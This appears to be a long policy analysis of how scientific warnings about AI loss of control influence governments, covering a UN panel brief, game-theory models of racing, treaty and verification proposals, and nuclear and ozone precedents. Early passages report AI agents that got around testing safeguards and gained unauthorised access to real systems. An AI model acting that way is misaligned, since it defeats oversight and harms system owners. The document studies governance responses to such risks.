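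Process tracing gives a rough idea of how much this evidence matters. Suppose a researcher first thinks there is a 30% chance that the brief prompted the Call. She then learns that Støre was phoning leaders five days before the brief came out. That would be perhaps 70% likely if the brief had not prompted the Call and 10% likely if it had, since he could have seen an early copy. Her estimate falls to about 6%.

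The Call's wording also gives little sign that the panel's brief influenced it. The Call mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which plainly refers to the breach, but governments could already have learned about that from the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. The Call does not mention the panel or the brief's most distinctive claim, that training methods can give agents goals of their own. Earlier drafts might still show that the panel's ideas were added and later removed. The panel could also have shared its findings privately with some of the signatories, but there is no public evidence that it did.

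The brief therefore probably did not cause the Call, though it may have made the Call easier to defend afterwards. Warnings from AI researchers and executives seem to have influenced the Call, because Støre gave them as his reason for acting and the text refers to them. The breach had ended about two months earlier without prompting anything similar. The issue seems to have become urgent only because of these warnings, and the General Assembly gave the leaders a date to work towards.

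### What had changed by December 2026

Some responses came quickly. *KI-ledere møtes for å prate om sikkerhet* (Skipperø, 2026) reported that heads of leading AI companies, including Amodei, were due at the White House on 29 September to discuss safety. In early October, *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, 2026) took up the panel's warning as a human rights issue. This suggests that the brief raised awareness well beyond the governments that sign AI declarations, and the panel's UN status may have helped.

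By early December, however, governments had not created the institution that the Call asked them to explore. Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. Such a body would need the participation of the countries where the main companies are based. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued in December that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but that it needed the support of the United States and China. The next UN Global Dialogue on AI is in New York in May 2027.

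Campaigners thought the signatories could do more without waiting for the two powers. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The Call's signatories together are a large market, so companies would have some reason to comply. But a country that barred them would lose access to some of the best models and might face American retaliation, and most governments also want their own economies to benefit from AI.

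### Mythos Preview and the American response

A laboratory's disclosure earlier in the year had led to much firmer action. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding its Mythos Preview model, which could find serious flaws in software that experts had considered secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* puts the number of flaws at more than ten thousand. The model prompted Vice President Vance's calls to the heads of AI companies.

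The administration then set up a voluntary review in which officials can examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) reports that the government had lifted its export controls on the models by mid-July, after Anthropic added safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to its latest model at the government's request.

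The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the UN brief. Officials heard about a specific capability, Vance acted after a briefing on it, and the review deals with the same kind of danger. The link to the June order is less clear, because the order concerned different models and the government may have had other reasons for issuing it.

It was easier for the US government to act because the danger was to American computer networks, officials could see what the model did, and the Commerce Department didn't need Congress or a treaty. Weiss thought research needs similar conditions to settle a decision. The administration could also present the review as part of the race with China. Rudaw quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI." The government was willing to take an American company's best models off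 the market in June, but it blocked global rules in September.

### What METR could not publish

Officials learned about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to tell them. Public analyses can also depend on what a developer chooses to disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, relied on internal data that Anthropic let METR see to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

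That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company accelerated its research could intensify the race. But withholding the details means that governments have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it, and METR has to accept the company's decision about what to reveal. The access was still valuable, because METR judged that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A government that relied on that report alone would have been misled.

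The UN panel had the same difficulty with the Hugging Face breach, since much of its evidence came from the two companies involved. To check the panel's conclusions, officials would have needed records that it could not compel anyone to release. Governments could reduce their dependence on companies by requiring developers to show unredacted evidence to officials in confidence. The American review does only part of this, because early access to a finished model lets officials test what it can do but not find out how quickly the company is building the next one.

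Officials would also need people who can judge the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they estimate is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Few other countries have an institute even that large.

### Whether only a crisis will bring fast progress

Chatham House had predicted much of this in March 2026, when Wilkinson and colleagues argued that binding international rules on frontier AI were nearly impossible in normal conditions. The United States has little reason to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would open its models to outsiders. Smaller countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. Better summits would not change these interests, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging and makes it harder for any one government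 to block action.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared three earlier crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. It led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but produced few international rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries mostly acted separately. From these cases, the researchers identified four things that help a crisis lead to lasting change. The table compares two of the cases with the Hugging Face breach.

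| What helps | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared view of the problem | Regulators understood how bank failures spread | Experts knew the flaw, and states condemned the harm to hospitals | Experts disagree about whether to blame training or the company |
| An authority that others accept | Central banks and finance ministries | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but only in Britain | The UN panel can advise but not decide |
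| Institutions that can act | The G20 and national regulators | National agencies, but no international body with jurisdiction | National regulators, but no international body that can bind developers |
| Incentives that point the same way | All major economies had failing banks | Many countries were hit, but few needed a treaty to recover | The United States expected new rules to cost it more than the breach had |

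On this account, the breach was never likely to produce a treaty, because it alarmed specialists but did little visible harm to the public and almost none to governments. Wilkinson and colleagues would have expected the limited results of September, though a theory that blames every failure on too small a crisis would be hard to disprove.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the hardest case for the paper's argument. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts and harmed every major economy. Governments failed to act together even though the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. A severe shared crisis is therefore not enough to make governments cooperate, and an AI disaster might lead each one to protect itself or blame a rival. The paper also found that countries left out of the talks after the financial crisis had to accept rules that others wrote.

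There is also some evidence that governments can act without a crisis. California passed a law and the European Union agreed on a code of practice without one, and the Commerce Department acted in response to a model's capabilities. None of these actions required a deal between rivals, so they do not contradict the narrower claim that fast progress on binding international rules needs a shock.

The larger difficulty is that the first convincing crisis might be irreversible. Bank regulators could write new rules after 2008 because the banks and the governments were still there. After a severe loss of control over AI, people might no longer be able to write new rules, so it would be much better for governments to learn from a breach like this one than to wait for something worse.

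Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, advise governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines, giving safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up back channels between rivals. Most of this would be useful even if a crisis never came. Without such preparation, leaders who suddenly want to act will have to use whatever text is available, much as the signatories of the Call settled for exploring an institution that nobody had yet designed.

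### When a laboratory raises the alarm

In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by Chatham House in September, Krasodomski (2026) argued that governments should take Anthropic's alarm seriously, but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

Anthropic's position on China gives the concern a concrete basis. In a policy paper, Anthropic described a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI as among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. On 12 September, a few days after Coxon and Hubinger had spoken out, Amodei published an article calling for measures to restrict China's progress. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a piece from the state-run *Global Times* reprinted by People's Daily Online, dismissed his case as self-interested. The *Global Times* has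 an obvious interest too, but the timing made it easy for Chinese readers to treat the safety warning and Amodei's call for restrictions as one campaign.

A warning can be true even if its source has an interest in the outcome. Officials can ask what the source gives up by issuing it and whether anyone else can confirm it. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, although it also gained publicity, and government officials could examine what the model did. Coxon gave up his job. Restrictions on Chinese competitors, by contrast, would cost Anthropic little and could benefit it considerably, so officials need independent reasons to support them. A government could reasonably accept Anthropic's evidence about its own models and still reject its advice on China.

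## When belief in a shared risk makes states willing to negotiate

A government can believe a warning about AI and still refuse to negotiate, because its best choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. A simple game between two states shows how dangerous they must think a race is before an agreement becomes attractive, and why that belief is often not enough. The payoffs are invented, so the exact thresholds matter less than the factors that raise or lower them.

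### A game between two states

Each state either races to build the most powerful AI or restrains itself. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, because both spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and both then get −40 instead of these payoffs.

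A state whose rival restrains gets 6 by restraining too. If it races, it can expect:

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p

This is more than 6 only when p is below 8%. Suppose both governments think the risk is 3% until a report convinces them it is 15%. The table shows what a state can expect before and after the report. The last column assumes the report also doubles the prize for racing alone.

| Outcome for a state | Risk of 3% | Risk of 15% | Risk of 15%, prize of 20 |
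|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Both race | 2.7 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| It restrains alone | −1.2 | −6 | −6 |

If both states believe the risk is 3%, each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2.7, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's self-interest leaves both worse off. If the report raises their estimate to 15%, an agreement to hold back becomes stable, because a state that breaks it gets 2.5 instead of 6.

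Belief in a shared risk does not make an agreement certain, because if its rival races, a state still does better by racing too, by 4 × (1 − p). The −40 for a catastrophe does not affect this difference, because the state would suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival whether or not it raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a similarly bleak result, in which rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

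Each state must now judge whether its rival will show restraint. At a risk of 15%, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 49% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 88% if the risk is 9%, and falls to 20% if the risk is 30%. A more alarming report therefore reduces the trust that an agreement needs, but some trust is always necessary. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that enforceable limits and agreed warning signs could replace trust, since restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained.

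Many reports also claim that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. If the same report doubles the prize states expect from winning alone to 20, the payoff from racing alone becomes 20 − 60p, and the threshold rises from 8% to about 23%. At a risk of 15%, that payoff is 11, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though both believe the warning. A report that tries to make readers take AI seriously by stressing the winner's power may therefore undo the effect of its warning.

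Verification can help in both cases. Suppose inspectors might catch a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that a state caught cheating gets the payoff for mutual racing. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of being caught is above 37% with the larger prize and a 15% risk, or above 43% with the original prize and a 3% risk. Good inspections could therefore sustain an agreement even between governments that doubt the danger. The threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* would also work by making racing alone less rewarding.

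*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race. If that is right, few states would ever gain the advantage of being the only one racing, so the temptation to cheat is smaller than in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When only one side believes the report

Now suppose the report convinces the first state that the risk is 15%, while the second still puts it at 3%. The second state races because racing is better for it whatever its rival does. The first expects this, so it races too, as it would have before the report, because −2.6 is better than −6.

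A government that believes a report on AI risk could try to persuade a rival that doesn't, but a state that only wanted to slow its rival down would issue the same warning. Governments can also fail to cooperate when both believe the report. If each has privately concluded that the risk is 15% but assumes the other still thinks it is 3%, each will expect the other to race.

A joint report can reduce this problem. When experts from both countries examine the same evidence and sign the same findings, each government learns about the danger and also learns that its rival has heard the same thing from experts the rival chose. A government learns only about the danger from a national report, and its rival may dismiss that report as propaganda.

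No existing report fully does this for the United States and China. Bengio (2026) lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers to the second International AI Safety Report, and the American government voted against appointing the UN panel. Even a report that both sides fully supported would show only what experts believed, and leaders might disagree with them.

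### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Reports on AI also describe who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

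A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared how the chance of disaster changes with what teams know about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give a 0% chance if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

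Teams that know nothing about their position gain too little from cutting safety to justify the added risk. When everyone's capability is public, the closest races are the most dangerous, because the leader reduces its safety just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, for example, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster.

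The risk also depends on enmity and the number of teams. When teams have full information, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. With five teams instead of two, and an enmity of 1, the risk with full information rises to 67%, and even teams that know nothing about anyone's capability face a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

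The result is compatible with the two-state game, because every team in the model already knows how dangerous it is to cut safety. Learning how close the race is makes matters worse. A scientific assessment of loss of control provides information about the danger, while a study of how far China is behind the United States provides information about the closeness of the race. If the model is right, the second kind of study could do harm even when it is accurate, especially if it also increases enmity.

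This creates a problem for verification, since inspectors who check whether a rival has stopped may also learn how capable it is. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The teams in their model also cannot make a binding deal, so the model describes the race a treaty would have to replace and offers little insight into how inspections would work under one.

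### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

The two-state game assumes that governments can agree on a probability of catastrophe. But warnings about AI often describe a threshold whose location nobody knows, such as a level of capability beyond which people could lose control. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. In theory, a known threshold can make a treaty almost enforce itself, because each country can see that missing the treaty's target would bring disaster. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

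*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how uncertainty about the threshold affects cooperation. The experiment divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

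The players first proposed a target and made a pledge, neither of which was binding, and then chose what to contribute. For some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips, or 15 per player. For other groups, a computer picked the threshold after the players had contributed, at random from a range centred on 150.

The width of the range of possible thresholds determines whether the last few chips are worth buying. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If it is between 140 and 160, the reduction is only 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player won't buy the chip. Cooperation should therefore collapse once the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

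| Threshold | Result for the ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced its risk by 7%, and the rest did not reduce theirs | 18% |

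The collapse came almost exactly where the theory predicted. The result on pledges may be the most relevant to AI summits, because players kept their pledges when the threshold was clear and mostly ignored them when it was very uncertain. Leaders might likewise ignore a declaration they have signed if the threshold for danger is very uncertain.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that cooperation survived uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. The size of the loss still matters. Doubling it to €30 would double the widest range of uncertainty about where the danger begins at which players should still cooperate, to about 31.6 chips. A report could therefore encourage cooperation by narrowing that range or by convincing governments that the loss would be greater. For AI, the range is probably too wide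 for warnings about the loss alone to work, so tests that show which capabilities are dangerous could be especially useful.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reports another experiment on climate thresholds, cites earlier evidence that players cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. This evidence gives some support for telling governments that a dangerous threshold exists before anyone can say where it is.

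The comparison with AI is imperfect because the players were students risking €15, not governments, and the experiment had no inspectors or penalties. One generous player could also make up for another's failure to contribute, whereas a single state that builds a dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone. But two governments that host most of the leading developers may find it easier to coordinate than ten strangers.

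### What the two-state game leaves out

The game models each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies build most frontier AI. An American president who wanted restraint would have to impose it on firms that are also racing one another, and a rival state would want to know whether the president could do so. Companies might also win exemptions that weaken the country's promise.

Leaders also have political incentives of their own. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A president might therefore gain votes from an agreement, but companies that oppose it can spend heavily on elections, and most voters may care more about prices or jobs.

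The game also assumes that both sides benefit equally from restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If mutual restraint froze the present gap and were worth only 2 to the state that was behind, that state would prefer to race alone whenever it put the risk below 16%. A report that convinced it the risk was 15% would narrowly fail to change its choice.

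Other states could break the agreement as well. If five states could each build a dangerous system and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five would keep it is 59%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

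Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly. A state that expects to face a rival again may restrain itself now because the rival could punish cheating by racing later. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as many rounds in which safe developers move more slowly and spend more than unsafe ones. But a state that thinks one breakthrough would give it permanent dominance has little reason to fear later retaliation.

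### Reports that draft an agreement

Even governments that want to restrain themselves need terms to negotiate over, and some reports propose them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, at a time when few concrete texts existed.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Developers had already exceeded that limit for several models by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

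To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips, using company records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. If those measures failed, it could disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

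The draft would also prohibit some research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to build a given system. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/81 as much computing power after four years, so a fixed limit would offer much less protection. They propose interviewing researchers as one way to check compliance, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

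They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, could expose secrets to inspectors, and might help authoritarian governments. It might also have to last for decades. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. A government that doubts this will find the drawbacks much harder to accept.

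The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less strict than MIRI's draft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a 2029 agreement between the United States and China not to race to superintelligence. They would let AI advance until it matched top human experts in 2035, then pause development until 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, companies would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be transparent. MIRI's draft would stop development earlier, before AI could automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could recognise the dangerous point early enough.

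The two-state game suggests why the milder plan may be easier to negotiate. If a strict treaty reduced the value of mutual restraint from 6 to 3, a state would be tempted to race alone whenever the risk was below 14%, rather than below 8%. Governments would therefore have to be more worried about the risk to accept the strict version. But a state that thought Plan A still left a serious chance of disaster might reasonably prefer the stricter terms.

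### How verification might work

Other reports take the terms as given and examine whether governments could check compliance with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on MIRI's draft and lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, but leaves open which research an agreement should ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers tracking and inspecting specialised AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that monitoring through hardware is feasible in principle, but some methods are much less mature than others.

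These studies are useful to negotiators because they list devices and inspections that states could use instead of relying on trust. They help less with political obstacles, which can make even a technically sound method unacceptable to a state that has to use it. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, including the possibility that a government will refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

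Gan adds that the longer a pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond. In one example, the follower begins six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader. That source of progress runs out when the leader stops, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years a secret project would need less than six months to catch up.

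In this example, an agreement can benefit both countries, after monitoring costs, for only the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides also do verified safety research, the period is 25.5 months. The longest of these periods is just over half the length of the five-year pause in Plan A.

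Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so they are not predictions. The mechanism is still a useful warning to treaty drafters that inspections good enough when a pause begins may be inadequate two years later. Negotiators could plan to strengthen monitoring over time, or limit how many new chips each side installs. In Gan's model, as in the simpler game, mutual racing remains stable even when cooperation is possible.

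### Whether governments have adopted these proposals

By early December 2026 no government was known to have adopted MIRI's draft, Plan A or a comparable treaty text as its negotiating position. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. They wanted a text ready in case that changed, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The leaders who signed the September Call asked only to explore an institution that could enable verification.

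In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in the British parliament to prevent the development of superintelligence. The bill, drafted by ControlAI, was meant as a first step towards international rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill, though ministers were considering narrower measures on national security.

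Later that month American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry, as Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Neither bill committed its government to negotiate, but both show that a campaign can turn a warning into a bill without persuading the people who conduct foreign policy.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wu reported that the two countries agreed on a way to communicate about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, but made no major breakthroughs. By mid-November, officials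 also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

These steps resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, but the resemblance is weak evidence that officials used the plan. Rival states have set up crisis channels for decades, and a channel for AI incidents is an obvious place to start. It also requires much less trust than a pause, since neither state has to slow its own development.

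## What earlier scientific warnings did for treaties

History shows what governments did when they faced a real catastrophe, while games and experiments can only suggest when states will negotiate. The closest precedents for AI are a 1946 plan to control atomic energy, the theory behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence, the 1983 nuclear winter studies, and the ozone research behind the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

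### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it needed a position for a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, chaired the group. They finished their report in about seven weeks.

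*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection alone could not prevent an arms race. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every step in every country. One type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also struggle to find a secret factory that used a method they had never heard of.

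The consultants' solution depended on the physical fact that no chain reaction is possible without uranium. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. If a country opened its own mine or plant, that would be a clear warning, early enough for others to respond.

Acheson's committee endorsed the plan in March, and President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it at the UN. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of it but added that punishment for violators would be automatic and that no country could veto it in the Security Council. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that he also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, before the United States had given up much.

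Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing enforcement. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nothing came of the vote because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

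A better plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", and find that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. They think the long argument about the veto was largely pointless, because if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have responded whatever the Security Council did.

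Within three months, the report had supplied most of an official American offer to give up the country's nuclear monopoly, which is more than any report on AI risk has achieved. The consultants also made a serious technical mistake in hoping that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never proved practical.

A scientist seems to have influenced the Soviet position as well. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned his government that it appeared to oppose all verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. The Wilson Center documents do not show that Stalin wanted an agreement, so the proposal may have been a symbolic use of expert advice.

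### The theory behind the ABM Treaty

In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study of this failure, *The Baruch Plan*, to help Americans prepare for a second round of strategic arms talks. The first round had just produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which let both sides keep their nuclear weapons but limited their defences against them.

Limiting defences can help deter a surprise attack. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 warheads, and an attacker could destroy 900 of its rival's before they left the ground. The remaining 100 would still be enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker also had a defence that could stop 100 warheads, it could strike without fear of retaliation. Its rival would anticipate this and build more missiles, so a defence could speed up the arms race.

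*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments consult, with creating the shared idea of arms control. No two nuclear-armed sides had fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models rather than experience. Some of these experts joined the Kennedy administration. Others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings, including the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

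Soviet leaders were not convinced at first that missile defence should be limited. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defence was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later, Leonid Brezhnev and President Nixon signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. Both countries could use their own satellites to check compliance, because missile defence needs very large radars that take years to build.

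This change fits Adler's argument, but there are other explanations. By 1972 the United States was building its own defence system, and Moscow had good reason to stop a technology where it might fall behind. Nixon had wanted the system, but after public protests the Senate came within one vote of rejecting it in 1969. By signing the treaty, he gave up something Congress might have refused to pay for anyway.

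*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Supporters of the ABM Treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage. The historian Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted the theory of Thomas Schelling, a leading American strategist, but that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". If the theory had persuaded both governments, they would probably have followed it for longer. The experts may mainly have shaped a deal that each government wanted for its own reasons.

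### The nuclear winter studies

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and in many of their simulated wars land temperatures fell to between −15°C and −25°C. A war could therefore starve countries that no bomb had hit, including the country that struck first.

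Sagan (1983) set out the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that many American officials read. He expected some of them to resist the findings, partly because they might feel rebuked for their part in the arms race. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), he wanted to cut the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons.

Sagan was already famous from television, and according to Smithsonian Magazine he debated nuclear winter before Congress and discussed it with Pope John Paul II. Soviet scientists reached similar results at about the same time. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who took part in a Soviet-American research exchange, agreed on Science Friday that this made the findings hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda. But the results were not fully independent, because a leading Soviet modeller had worked at an American climate centre.

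Scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold heat and slow cooling. Michael MacCracken, who worked with global models, told Retro Report that those models showed a much smaller effect on the climate than Sagan had described. Some began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* described a consensus at the time that some version of nuclear winter would follow an attack, despite disagreement about thresholds and duration. Even a milder cooling could ruin harvests, but the dispute gave officials a reason to wait.

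No treaty on nuclear winter followed. The closest was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. Both men talked about the studies. In 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as we know it. Gorbachev named Sagan as an influence when he met Reagan in 1988, and said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already supported.

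Gorbachev's statements are fairly good evidence of conceptual use, though he also needed to rescue a failing economy and gained prestige by agreeing with famous scientists. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. The treaty's terms are also evidence against the studies' influence. The treaty eliminated about 2,700 missiles but left the two countries with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than Sagan thought safe.

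Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the later loss of interest in the subject mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and a problematic mixture of science and politics. NTI (2023), a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, concludes that the idea of nuclear winter shaped the American policy debate of the 1980s, a weaker claim than saying it led to a treaty.

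### The ozone assessments and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments agreed to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting production. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. A major international assessment followed in 1986.

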